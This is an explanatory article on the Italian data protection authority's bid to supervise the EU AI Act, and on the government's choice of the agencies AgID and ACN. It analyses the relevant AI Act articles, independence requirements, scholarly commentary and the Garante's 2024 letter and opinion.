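# The Italian data protection authority's campaign to become the national authority for the EU AI Act

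## What the EU AI Act asks of national authorities, and the three Italian bodies

In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), asked Parliament and the government to make it the national authority for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The government preferred the Agenzia per l'Italia digitale (AgID), its agency for digital administration, and the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN), its agency for cybersecurity. Parliament confirmed that choice in Law 132 of 2025. A 2026 draft decree would give the Garante a limited supervisory role.

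The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which can endanger people's safety or fundamental rights when used in areas such as hiring, policing or border checks. Member states do much of the enforcement, and each chooses its own authorities. Italy's freedom to choose AgID and ACN depends on a few articles of the Act and on what kind of body each of the three candidates is.

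### The two jobs in Article 70

The European Commission's *Article 70*, the consolidated text of the provision, requires each state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the "notified bodies", the organisations that examine certain AI systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems that are on the market or in use, orders corrections and imposes penalties.

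Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, for example, counts as high-risk, but under the European Commission's *Article 43* its maker checks its compliance without an outside certifier, so the notifying authority has no role. The market surveillance authority, however, is entitled under the European Commission's *Article 74* to the technical documentation and the data that the maker used for training and testing. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and other means of checking have failed. A rejected applicant who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the same authority.

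The notifying authority is responsible for the competence of notified bodies, which check some biometric systems. If a company sells software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, and it has not fully applied a harmonised European technical standard (or none exists), a notified body must examine its quality management and documentation. Among the high-risk uses that mainly threaten fundamental rights, only biometrics currently has this outside check, although the Commission can extend it to the others. Market surveillance was therefore a much more valuable role than notification for a body concerned with rights.

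Article 70(1) requires the national authorities to "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias", in order "to safeguard the objectivity of their activities and tasks" and to ensure that the Act is applied. Their members must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. The article's first paragraph contains no rule on who appoints or may dismiss the head of an authority, or on whether a minister may give instructions.

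The same paragraph lets one body do both jobs or several bodies share them, so the Act favoured neither the Garante's bid for the whole role nor the government's pair of agencies. Article 70(3) requires an authority's permanent staff to have, between them, an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and to know the relevant standards and law. None of the three Italian bodies had all of this expertise in 2024, though each could claim part of it.

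The Act divides market surveillance among several authorities by default, so there was never quite a single role to win. Article 74 assigns AI in products such as medical devices to the authority that already oversees the product, and AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services to the financial supervisor. States may depart from both defaults if they ensure coordination. Every state must also choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the Act.

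### Where data protection authorities come in

Article 74(8) gives data protection authorities their strongest argument for a role under the Act. It covers AI for law enforcement, for migration, asylum and border control, and for the administration of justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used for those purposes. Examples include tools that assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or help a judge research the law. As market surveillance authorities for these systems, states must name either "the competent data protection supervisory authorities" or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions" set out in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice.

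No state has to give these areas to its data protection authority, but any other body it chooses must meet the same conditions, which are much stricter than those in Article 70(1). Under the directive, the authority must act with complete independence, and its members may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. It must have its own staff and a separate public budget. Members serve for at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the requirements of the post. The directive allows a government to appoint members through a transparent procedure, so a body can qualify even if ministers choose its leaders, provided that ministers cannot direct it or dismiss its members at will.

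Recital 159 of the Act's explanatory preamble (as published by the Council of the European Union on adoption) similarly calls for "complete independence" for the authorities that supervise biometric systems used in policing, border control and justice, and for access to all the personal data those systems process. Recitals are not binding on their own, and this one mentions only biometrics, so it mainly helps explain Article 74(8) rather than adding a duty.

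Under Article 43, the Article 74(8) authority must also assess any biometric system that needs outside assessment and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The maker cannot choose a notified body instead. The authority would examine a facial recognition system before the police started using it and supervise it afterwards.

There is also a European precedent. Article 74(9) gives market surveillance of the AI used by the EU's own institutions to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is their data protection authority. This shows that the EU's legislators thought a data protection body capable of the work. But the provision does not bind member states, and the legislators did not write the same rule for them.

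The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except where it is strictly necessary for one of a few aims, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A state that wants to use those exceptions must first pass detailed national rules. Under Article 5(3), each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or from "an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding". In an emergency the police may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. Either a judge or a data protection authority could fill the authorising role, so Article 5(3) is a weak basis for any exclusive claim. Whichever body the state chooses, Article 5(4) requires the police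 to report each use to both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority.

Article 77 allows bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including data protection authorities and equality bodies, to obtain the documentation that the Act obliges companies to keep, if they need it for their own work. If the documentation does not settle whether somebody has broken fundamental rights law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 77*. Member states had until 2 November 2024 to publish a list of these bodies. Article 77 does not give them the power to fine anyone under the AI Act or to take a system off the market.

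### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not affect the choice of authorities.

| Provision | Applies from | Change in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(3), authorisation of real-time biometric identification | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Article 70, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Only paragraph 8, on guidance to businesses |
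| Article 74(8), police, borders, justice and democracy | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Article 77, fundamental rights bodies | 2 August 2026 | Requests now go through the market surveillance authority |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |

An Article 74(8) authority has had to exist since August 2026, but the main duties it will enforce do not apply until December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. However, older systems intended for public authorities, including much police software, must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason the European Union gave for delaying the duties was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

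The change to Article 77 gives bodies like the Garante less direct but broader access to companies' AI Act documentation. Under the old wording, the Garante could ask a company directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask that authority, which has to provide the material without undue delay, obtaining it from the company if necessary. The new paragraph covers "any information or documentation", and the right is no longer limited to the listed high-risk uses. Recital 36 of the amending regulation also preserves every power that these bodies have under other laws. The Garante can therefore still demand information directly from a company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whenever the case involves personal data. It depends on the market surveillance authority only for documents it could not obtain under the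 GDPR.

The amendments also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also has sole charge of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. If a large AI developer sold a CV-screening tool that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise only the employers who use the tool. A national authority that suspects a breach by the developer can ask the AI Office to act, through the single point of contact, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

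National authorities continue to supervise AI for the administration of justice and systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. It is less clear who supervises a commercial supplier that sells the police a tool built on the supplier's own model. As worded, the new Article 75 may well make the AI Office responsible for supervising the supplier and leave the national authority to supervise the police force.

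### The Garante, AgID and ACN

Italian law has a category of "independent administrative authorities", but the Constitution does not define it. Since the 1970s, Parliament has created each one by a separate statute. Under Article 95 of the Constitution, the Prime Minister directs the government's general policy and ministers answer for their departments, but none of the independent authorities takes directions from either. The courts review their decisions. Methods of appointment vary, and an authority can be independent even if the government proposes its members, as it does for Consob, the securities regulator.

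An agency (*agenzia*), by contrast, is defined by Legislative Decree 300 of 1999, the general law on agencies, as a technical body that serves the public administration. It has autonomy in its operations but is subject to a minister's powers of direction and oversight.

The Garante belongs to the first group. Parliament created it with Law 675 of 1996, and it now operates under the Privacy Code, Legislative Decree 196 of 2003. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two of its four members, who serve a single seven-year term and choose their own president. The jurist Pasquale Stanzione has been president since 2020. No minister can remove members, and the GDPR forbids them to take instructions and permits their dismissal only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for the post. Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee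 data protection, so an Italian government could not lawfully remove the Garante's independence. The Garante is also Italy's supervisor under Directive 2016/680, so it qualifies under Article 74(8) without further legislation.

Parliamentary parties elect the members, so the choice is political, but the majority that elects a member cannot then tell that member how to decide a case.

The Garante had also dealt with AI well before the Act. In 2021 it gave an unfavourable opinion on the Interior Ministry's proposed live facial recognition system for the police, SARI Real Time, because no law provided a sufficient basis for it. In 2023 it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of users in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month.

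Decree-Law 83 of 2012 created AgID and placed it under the oversight of the Prime Minister or a delegated minister, who also appoints its director general after a public selection. The decree gives the director no special protection against removal. Before its work on AI, AgID wrote the three-year plans for information technology in the public administration and administered the rules of SPID, the national digital identity system. It also vetted and supervised the companies that provide electronic signatures and certified email. This is similar to a notifying authority's work, so AgID had a reasonable claim to that role on experience alone.

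ACN is younger and nearer to the centre of government. Decree-Law 82 of 2021 gives the Prime Minister sole charge of the overall direction of cybersecurity policy, and the power to appoint and dismiss the agency's director general after a decision of the Council of Ministers. The Prime Minister also issues the directives on cybersecurity and the provisions needed to organise and run the agency. The director general's term lasts at most four years and can be renewed. ACN responds to cyberattacks, certifies the security of technology products and supervises operators of essential services, with powers to inspect and to fine. It therefore had experience of enforcement against companies, but its brief was network security and had little to do with discrimination or privacy.

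The two agencies can make a respectable case that they satisfy Article 70(1). The paragraph concerns how an authority exercises its powers, and an agency under government oversight can decide individual cases impartially. Article 74(8) also helps them, because there the EU's legislators referred to rules that provide freedom from instructions and protection from dismissal, and they made no such reference for the general role. The agencies' case is weakest on the state's own use of AI. AgID promotes AI in public offices, and a market surveillance authority that answers to the Prime Minister has to investigate ministries that answer to the same person. In its March 2024 letter, the Garante asked for more independence than the text of Article 70(1) clearly requires.

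The agencies' case is much harder to make in the areas covered by Article 74(8). In 2010 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Germany (case C-518/07) because its regional governments oversaw the authorities that supervised data protection in the private sector. The Court held that "complete independence" excluded any such oversight, and that the risk of political influence on an authority's decisions was enough to breach it. Directive 2016/680 also uses the phrase "complete independence". ACN's structure does not seem compatible with that requirement, because the agency works under the Prime Minister's directives and the Prime Minister can dismiss its director. Italy would have had to rewrite ACN's founding law before the agency could credibly supervise police use of AI.

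## The letter of March 2024: the claim to the whole role

The Garante had proposed itself as Italy's AI supervisor before the AI Act was final. In February 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, sent a memorandum to the Industry Committee of the Chamber of Deputies, which was holding an inquiry into AI and Italian business. The memorandum, *Memoria del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, repeated a suggestion he had made at a hearing two years earlier.

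During the previous legislature, which ended in 2022, the government had warned Parliament that the Act would be costly to administer and slow to implement, because national authorities would receive responsibilities in which member states had little expertise. Stanzione answered in the memorandum that the Garante could apply the Act quickly and at lower cost, since it already dealt with automated decisions, and that companies could satisfy both sets of rules through one authority. The memorandum did not estimate the savings. Giorgia Meloni's government did not necessarily share the earlier government's concerns.

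### The 2021 opinion behind the claim

The memorandum relied on EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) for its central proposal, and so did the letter that followed in March. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They issued the opinion in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the Act.

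The two bodies wanted every member state to name its data protection authority as national AI supervisor. They argued that these authorities already applied data protection law to AI systems and had "to some extent" an understanding of the technology and its risks to fundamental rights. This choice, they said, would lead member states to interpret the rules more consistently and give companies a single point of contact wherever an AI system used personal data. The opinion also asked the legislators to state that AI supervisors must be "completely independent".

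The Garante was citing the opinion of the EDPB, of which it is a member. More importantly, the legislators had this advice for nearly three years and did not follow it for the general role. They let each state choose its authority and wrote a milder independence requirement into Article 70.

The opinion also casts doubt on the promise of low cost. It warned that the EDPS would need "significantly higher financial and human resources" for its own new duties, and that poorly defined tasks might endanger its data protection work. The EDPB renewed its demand for the supervisory role in July 2024, but again on condition that the authorities received more staff and money, according to the jurist Marco Cappai in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Garante could probably have started sooner than a newly created body, but it is much less clear that it would have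 been cheaper than AgID and ACN.

### A letter against an announced decision

The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. Later that month Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, told the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that a coming bill would give supervision to AgID and ACN. Legge Zero's *IA*, a newsletter issue from late March, presents the Garante's letter as one of the reactions to that interview. Stanzione therefore most likely knew which agencies the government preferred, although the letter mentions neither.

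Stanzione's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024) is dated 25 March. It was addressed to Prime Minister Meloni, Senate president Ignazio La Russa and Chamber president Lorenzo Fontana. Its legal basis was the GDPR provision that lets data protection authorities advise parliaments and governments, so it was not binding.

On 17 April, the publishing group Class Editori reported that Butti had confirmed the choice of AgID and ACN at the group's AI conference. It also reported that the Garante's chances seemed to be disappearing, though the cabinet did not approve the bill until 23 April.

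The March letter seems to have been the Garante's only formal letter on the subject in 2024. Stanzione repeated the claim to the whole role in a July speech, which Razzante (2024) covered in *Il Garante*, and the Garante issued its opinion of 2 August 2024 at the government's request. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025) describes hearings and consultations in which Stanzione pressed the point "forcefully". It also states that the claim rested on the Garante's knowledge of the subject and did not come from a mere desire for power. The two motives are compatible, and neither determines whether the Garante's arguments are sound.

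In the letter, Stanzione asked for all the functions in Article 70, both market surveillance and the notifying role. The government would keep the general promotion of AI and the secondary rules that fill in the details of legislation. Almost all of his reasoning concerned surveillance. He made no real case for the notifying role, which he described only as receiving notifications "for control purposes", leaving out the oversight of certifiers.

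### Does Article 70 require an independent authority?

Stanzione began with the Act's purpose, which is to protect fundamental rights as well as to encourage innovation. AI can affect those rights in almost any field, so he argued that the requirement for authorities to act "independently" pointed to a body with strict guarantees of independence. The February memorandum had drawn on the philosopher Norberto Bobbio to argue that majority rule has limits where individual liberties are concerned, so the body supervising those liberties should not depend on the majority.

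The argument is good as policy but weak as a reading of Article 70. The letter itself is worded cautiously, stating that the impact on rights "suggests" an independent authority.

A recital of the Act lets states appoint any kind of public entity, as long as it exercises its powers independently. Delle Cave (2024), in *La tutela da e per l'I.A*, concluded that nothing prevented Italy from choosing AgID, although a true independent authority would fit the Act's description better. Villani (2024), in *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, also read the Act as leaving the type of body open, but found it natural to require independence of authorities that can investigate and order corrections. Cappai wrote that AgID and ACN might be independent enough for the Act's purposes, but were certainly not independent authorities. On this reading, the government's choice was open to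 criticism, but it was not unlawful for the general role.

### The missing half of Article 74(8)

The letter next stated that the Act expressly obliges states to designate data protection authorities for certain systems. It quoted Article 74(8), on AI for policing, borders, justice and democratic processes, as proof. The quotation ends just before the words that allow a state to choose "any other authority" meeting the same conditions, so designating a data protection authority appears to be required rather than optional.

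The Commission's draft already contained this alternative. In 2021, the EDPB-EDPS opinion criticised the draft for naming data protection authorities only "alternatively with some other authorities". Stanzione relied on that opinion, but his quotation left out the option it had pointed out.

For these areas alone, the omission makes little practical difference. The Garante was the obvious candidate because it already met the conditions and ACN did not. Cappai quotes the provision in full and still says it explicitly reserves competence for the Garante.

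The omission matters more when Stanzione moves from these areas to the whole Act. He described data protection authorities as the only ones for which the Act reserves any competence, and concluded that the Garante should have all the functions in Article 70. But Cappai compares the provision with Article 74(6), which assigns AI in financial services to the financial supervisors. That paragraph gives no reason to think the Bank of Italy should supervise AI in schools. If anything, a special rule for police and courts implies that the legislators did not want the same rule everywhere.

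The remaining argument is practical. If the Garante supervises the sensitive areas anyway, giving it the rest removes the boundary between two authorities. A company might sell the same facial recognition product to the police and to a stadium operator. Under a divided system, the Garante would supervise the police's use and ACN the stadium's, and the two could disagree about the same software.

### Experience and double work

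The Garante's experience was a stronger argument. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The Garante had been applying such rules for years. Stanzione listed cases on police facial recognition, algorithms used against tax evasion, health records and gig-economy platforms. The Court of Cassation had fully upheld one of the platform decisions in 2023. The Garante had also run an AI unit since 2021, which Stanzione said was the first at a European data protection authority.

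That experience covers AI that uses personal data. Software that controls the pressure in a gas network can be high-risk without using any, and the Garante had no evident advantage there. Delle Cave thought the Garante risked being "too much" or "too little" for such a broad field, and suggested that its staff shortages might explain the government's preference.

In the letter, the Garante also promised less paperwork. The AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The GDPR often requires them to assess the same system's risks to personal data, and the AI Act lets them build the fundamental rights assessment on that one. With the Garante in charge, one authority could have dealt with both. Cappai describes another overlap, in which a single failure may count as both a data breach under the GDPR and a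 serious incident under the AI Act.

These savings would have been real, but the Garante exaggerated when it called conflicts of competence "inevitable" under any other arrangement. It also overstated how far it could remove them. Even if it had been given every role under Article 70, it would by default have shared oversight with the financial and product supervisors.

### Would another choice have been illegal?

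The letter's sharpest passage concerns Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which both require independent authorities to oversee the protection of personal data. If Italy chose another AI supervisor, Stanzione wrote, its law would have to regulate coordination with the Garante to protect the Garante's powers, or the law would be illegitimate under EU law.

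Stanzione wrote that choosing AgID and ACN without adequate coordination would be illegal, not that choosing them would be illegal in itself. Adequate coordination is not hard to achieve. The GDPR applies directly in Italy, so the Garante keeps its powers over personal data even if an Italian AI law never mentions them. The AI Act also contains express savings clauses for data protection law, as Lattanzi (2026) notes in *Protezione dei dati personali tra AI Act e Convenzione quadro*. An Italian law would breach the two articles if it removed the Garante's powers or subordinated them to a government agency, but not merely by giving ACN a different job under a different regulation.

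EU law also requires some coordination. Article 74(10) of the Act requires states to facilitate coordination between market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining compliance with the GDPR must consult the data protection authority and may not contradict its decisions. Cappai, following the EDPB, applies this duty of sincere cooperation to AI supervision.

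So the illegality argument supports good coordination rules much more strongly than it supports appointing the Garante. The choice of agency could itself break EU law only in the areas covered by Article 74(8).

### Cappai's case for dividing the work

Cappai gives the most developed reason for not giving the Garante the whole role. The AI Act protects rights, but it is also a product safety law, and the two aims sometimes conflict. To find out whether a recruitment system disadvantages an ethnic minority, its maker may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally bars it from using. Article 10(5) of the Act permits this use under strict conditions. A supervisor whose main task is data protection might interpret that permission more narrowly than one concerned with reliable technology, and both interpretations could be lawful.

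Cappai's main example is the Garante's treatment of OpenAI. In September 2024 the company signed an agreement with GEDI, the publisher of *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, to use their articles in ChatGPT's news searches and to train its algorithms. Two months later the Garante warned that the agreement might violate the GDPR, partly because the risk assessment was inadequate. Cappai observes that such an agreement can also protect copyright, which is a fundamental right, and improve the technology. The Garante was entitled to be strict, but a legislator may reasonably want another body to weigh those interests under the AI Act.

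The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Garante acted under the GDPR and would have kept that power whoever supervised the AI Act. Dividing the work prevents one body from applying its outlook to both laws, but a company still has to satisfy the stricter of the two.

Cappai accepted the agencies as supervisors and focused on their relations with the Garante. Cappai wanted Italian law to specify what happens if ACN refuses or ignores a request for a technical test under Article 77, and to allow such requests for systems outside the high-risk category. Cappai also wanted the Garante to have the staff and money to deal with AI.

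Cappai's scheme separates political direction from supervision. Cappai therefore saw no need for the Garante to help write the national AI strategy, but wanted it to take part in coordinating enforcement. In Cappai's view, that coordination should happen in a neutral forum without ministries, not in the committee the government planned at the Prime Minister's office. This would address most of the letter's concerns about conflicts and duplication, but not the objection to having the Prime Minister's agencies supervise ministries.

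### What other countries chose

Other governments also passed over their data protection authorities. In 2024, Villani recorded three early choices: Spain had created a special AI agency, the Netherlands had indicated its data protection authority, and Austria had turned to its telecommunications regulator. Only the Dutch choice resembled what Stanzione wanted. Cappai counts Spain's agency, along with the Danish and German choices, among the government agencies that states preferred to independent authorities.

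The closest parallel to the Italian dispute is in Germany. Its federal and state data protection authorities also asked to enforce the AI Act, and the EDPB's July 2024 statement backed them, as heise online's *EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation* reported. The German authorities also lost the general role to a government agency.

Denmark divided the work under a law in force since August 2025. Its Agency for Digital Government has the main role, while the data protection authority and the administration of the courts have narrower surveillance tasks.

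## The government bill and the Garante's narrower requests, April to August 2024

On 23 April 2024, four weeks after the Garante's letter, the cabinet approved a bill that named AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities. Prime Minister Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented it to the Senate in May as Act 1146. Butti said at the press conference that Meloni had chosen an ordinary bill because she wanted a real debate in Parliament. This choice gave the Garante time to ask for amendments.

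### Articles 18 and 22 of the bill

*L'applicazione dell'AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore* (Rabitti and Bassan, 2024) reproduces the original wording of Article 18. AgID would approve and monitor the certifiers, which made it the notifying authority, and would also promote AI in general. ACN would supervise AI systems, with powers to inspect and penalise, which made it the market surveillance authority, and would promote AI for cybersecurity.

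The two agencies would jointly run regulatory sandboxes, supervised test environments for new AI systems. They would have to consult the Defence Ministry about systems with possible military uses, but Article 18 did not require them to consult the Garante about systems that use personal data.

The bill would create a committee at the Prime Minister's office to coordinate the agencies. Its members would be the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the office's Department for Digital Transformation. The agencies would have a general duty to cooperate with the independent authorities, but none of those authorities would have a seat on the committee. Article 18 also contained a savings clause preserving the Garante's functions.

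Article 22 of the bill let the government adapt Italian law to the AI Act by legislative decree, after consulting the Garante. Those decrees would formally designate the authorities, but the designation had to be consistent with the bill's chapter on governance, so the government could not easily use them to reopen the choice. Rabitti and Bassan noticed that the list of subjects for the decrees left out cooperation between the agencies and the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act.

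### The government's reasons

The government wrote in a regulatory impact analysis of May 2024 that it had chosen existing bodies for the expertise they already had "in particularly specialised fields such as cybersecurity". The analysis is printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024).

This is a good reason for choosing AgID, which has experience vetting digital service providers, but only a partial reason for choosing ACN. Cybersecurity is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, but the AI Act also has rules on data quality and human oversight. An ACN inspector examining a CV-screening tool, for example, would have to judge whether its training data were representative. The Garante was also an existing body with relevant expertise. In the analysis's chapter on comparing the options, the government did not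 compare its choice with the Garante or a new authority. It also held no public consultation. It listed the ministries it had worked with, its committee of experts and a department of the European Commission, but not the Garante.

The government called AgID and ACN "two independent authorities", following the scheme of the AI Act. This was wrong as a description of their status in Italian law, because both are agencies. The government may have meant only that they would act independently, as Article 70 requires, but it did not discuss who could instruct or dismiss their directors.

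Butti was more direct after the law passed. In an October 2025 interview with Astorri, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, he said it was "a political choice" to use two agencies with specific expertise inside the Prime Minister's office. He said Spain had done something similar, although it had created a new agency. He also said other authorities, such as the communications regulator AGCom, kept their own powers.

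Butti's answer is a fair defence of the government's right to choose, since the Act leaves the choice to each state. But it does not address the main concern about independence, which arises when ACN has to decide whether to penalise a ministry.

Rabitti and Bassan offer the government a better argument, which is that the EU did not create an independent agency for AI either and instead put the AI Office inside the Commission. They consider the Italian choice partly consistent with that model, in which technical bodies supervise and political bodies set strategy. But the parallel fails for the public sector's own use of AI, where the objection is strongest. The EU made the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for supervising its institutions' AI, whereas the Italian bill gave supervision of ministries' AI to an agency under the Prime Minister.

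In an opinion on the bill, which Rabitti and Bassan quote, the Commission also wrote that the designated authorities must be as independent as Directive 2016/680 requires data protection authorities to be in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. Rabitti and Bassan treat this as a minimum for the agencies generally. If they are right, the Commission was asking for more than Article 70(1) does. But the Commission's wording closely follows Article 74(8), so it may have had only those areas in mind. On either reading, ACN would not have been independent enough in those areas.

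### The coalition's proposal for a new authority

Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, three civil society organisations, agreed with the Garante that the national AI authority should be independent, but did not want the Garante to fill the role. *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), their paper, proposed a new independent authority in March. Legge Zero reported that the organisations received the news about AgID and ACN "with astonishment and disappointment". They then renewed their proposal.

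The coalition wanted Parliament to choose the authority's members through a transparent procedure, and no minister to be responsible for its work. It also wanted members to serve longer than a parliamentary term so that appointments would not follow the electoral cycle. The Garante already met most of these conditions. The coalition's model was ANAC, the anti-corruption authority, whose board serves a single six-year term, while Parliament normally lasts five years.

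The main disagreement was over how broad the authority's concerns should be. The coalition argued that AI raises ethical, social and economic questions well beyond personal data, and that an existing body would bring its old agenda and habits with it. It gave the example of AgID, which was already busy with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet. The new authority it wanted would employ social scientists as well as engineers and lawyers, keep a public register of the algorithms that public offices use, and work closely with the Garante to draw on its experience of privacy.

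The coalition's argument about breadth is a reasonable answer to the Garante's claim to the whole role, but the coalition was less convincing on fragmentation. A new authority would have had to share cases with the Garante whenever an AI system used personal data, and the Garante had promised to remove that overlap. The coalition also asked for adequate funds without estimating the cost. It had some stake in the proposal, since it suggested that the authority work with Privacy Network's own observatory of public-sector algorithms.

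The final text of the Act gave states until August 2025 to name their authorities, so the coalition had more time than it believed. It had written that states would have three months after the Act's publication. Hermes Center's *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), a new edition with an addendum dated January 2025, still called for an independent authority.

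### Rabitti and Bassan on the existing authorities

Rabitti and Bassan, law professors at Roma Tre University, started from a different problem: whichever authority held the general role would share almost every market with other regulators. They did not object to AgID as notifying authority, because that work involves only technical judgement. They thought the independence question was serious for ACN, and reported that most scholars who proposed an alternative to ACN preferred the Garante.

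They describe Italian regulation as a matrix in which some authorities supervise one sector, such as banking, energy or transport, and others supervise one subject across all sectors, such as competition or data protection. AI supervision would be another cross-sector task. Under their scheme, ACN would have exclusive charge of the security of AI systems and would advise the other authorities on request. The existing authorities would judge the systems' effects. For instance, the competition authority would handle the case if a pricing algorithm helped companies collude, and the Garante would handle it if the algorithm misused customers' data.

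Rabitti and Bassan wanted the law to set the boundaries between the authorities' powers immediately. Italy's competition and communications authorities had litigated for years in the administrative courts over which of them could act against unfair commercial practices, and Rabitti and Bassan feared similar disputes. They thought the bill's sentence on cooperation was too brief and doubted that a later decree would be enough. They also wanted the Article 77 bodies to be listed immediately, including the Garante and AGCom.

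The scheme is sensible about effects on markets, but it gives ACN a narrower role than the AI Act requires. A market surveillance authority must enforce all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those unrelated to security. Italy would have had to name the existing regulators as market surveillance authorities too in order to give them the other requirements, which the Act permits but the bill did not do.

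### The July speech and hearing

After the bill reached the Senate, Stanzione still called the Garante the most suitable authority for the AI Act in *Regolare il futuro* (2024), his 3 July speech presenting the Garante's annual report. He also appealed again to Bobbio on the limits of majority rule.

Stanzione added mostly a list of cases. The Garante had intervened over ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the companion chatbot Replika, and had checked the "intelligent" video surveillance used by the city of Trento. It had also warned against profiling taxpayers with data scraped from the web, since errors in the data would spread into the tax authorities' decisions. He said these cases explained why the AI Act reserved some competence for data protection authorities.

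The cases are good evidence of the Garante's experience, but they also slightly weaken the claim, because Stanzione himself said data protection law would still govern the core of AI after the AI Act.

On 24 July the Garante gave evidence on the bill to a joint sitting of the Senate's 8th and 10th committees. It later cited this hearing and the March letter as places where it had stated its position on the choice of authorities. In a May 2025 memorandum to the Chamber, it described the hearing and the August opinion as its first comments on the bill's original text.

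### The opinion of 2 August

The Prime Minister's office had asked for a formal opinion, which the Garante adopted on 2 August as decision no. 477. By then the bill had been before the Senate for more than two months. The GDPR requires governments to consult the data protection authority while preparing such a bill, but they do not have to follow its advice.

Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024) is favourable, with ten conditions and one observation, a weaker kind of recommendation. The Garante wrote that it "takes note" of the government's choice of authorities and restated what it had said in March and at the hearing, but none of the ten conditions asked the government to replace AgID or ACN.

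Seven conditions concerned the bill's content, including health data, children's consent and AI in recruitment. The other three concerned governance. The requests below all come from those three conditions or from the observation.

| Subject | The bill | The Garante's request | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI strategy | Prime Minister's office, in agreement with AgID and ACN | A part for the Garante on matters within its remit | Condition |
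| Coordination committee | Two agency heads and a department head | A seat for one of the Garante's four members | Condition |
| Individual cases | General duty to cooperate | Exchange of information and consultation of the Garante | Condition |
| Savings clause | Protects the Garante's functions | Explicit extension to the bill's own rules that affect personal data | Condition |
| Article 74(8) areas | No specific criterion | Designation of the Garante | Condition |
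| Sandboxes | Run by AgID and ACN | "Adequate involvement" of the Garante | Condition |
| Police biometric identification | No specific criterion | Rules on authorisation, and a named authority | Condition |
| Article 77 bodies | No list | Inclusion of the Garante | Observation |

The request about individual cases would probably have mattered more in daily work than the committee seat, which would have made the Garante one member out of four. If ACN inspected a hiring tool and found that its maker had trained it on applicants' medical records, for example, ACN would have had to send the Garante the file and ask for its opinion. The Garante would have had a lighter duty to AgID and ACN, sending them "information" rather than the file when it came across a matter for them in its own cases. The Garante did not ask for its opinions to bind the agencies.

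The wider savings clause was a response to the bill's rules on personal data. Article 8, for example, let researchers use certain health data to develop AI if they notified the Garante and it did not block them within thirty days. The Garante wanted the law to state that it could still investigate and penalise them after the thirty days. Otherwise, a researcher might have argued that the Garante's silence amounted to approval.

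The Garante asked for less on sandboxes than it could have. It called its involvement "appropriate", although Article 57 of the AI Act already requires national authorities to involve the data protection authority in any sandbox that processes personal data and to give it a part in supervising that processing.

The Garante again described its designation for the Article 74(8) areas as an obligation, although the Act allows an alternative. The request was still well founded, since ACN did not qualify. It was also much more modest than the March claim. The Garante now sought designation "albeit for the limited purposes" of Article 74(8), and asked for procedures to coordinate its work with the two agencies.

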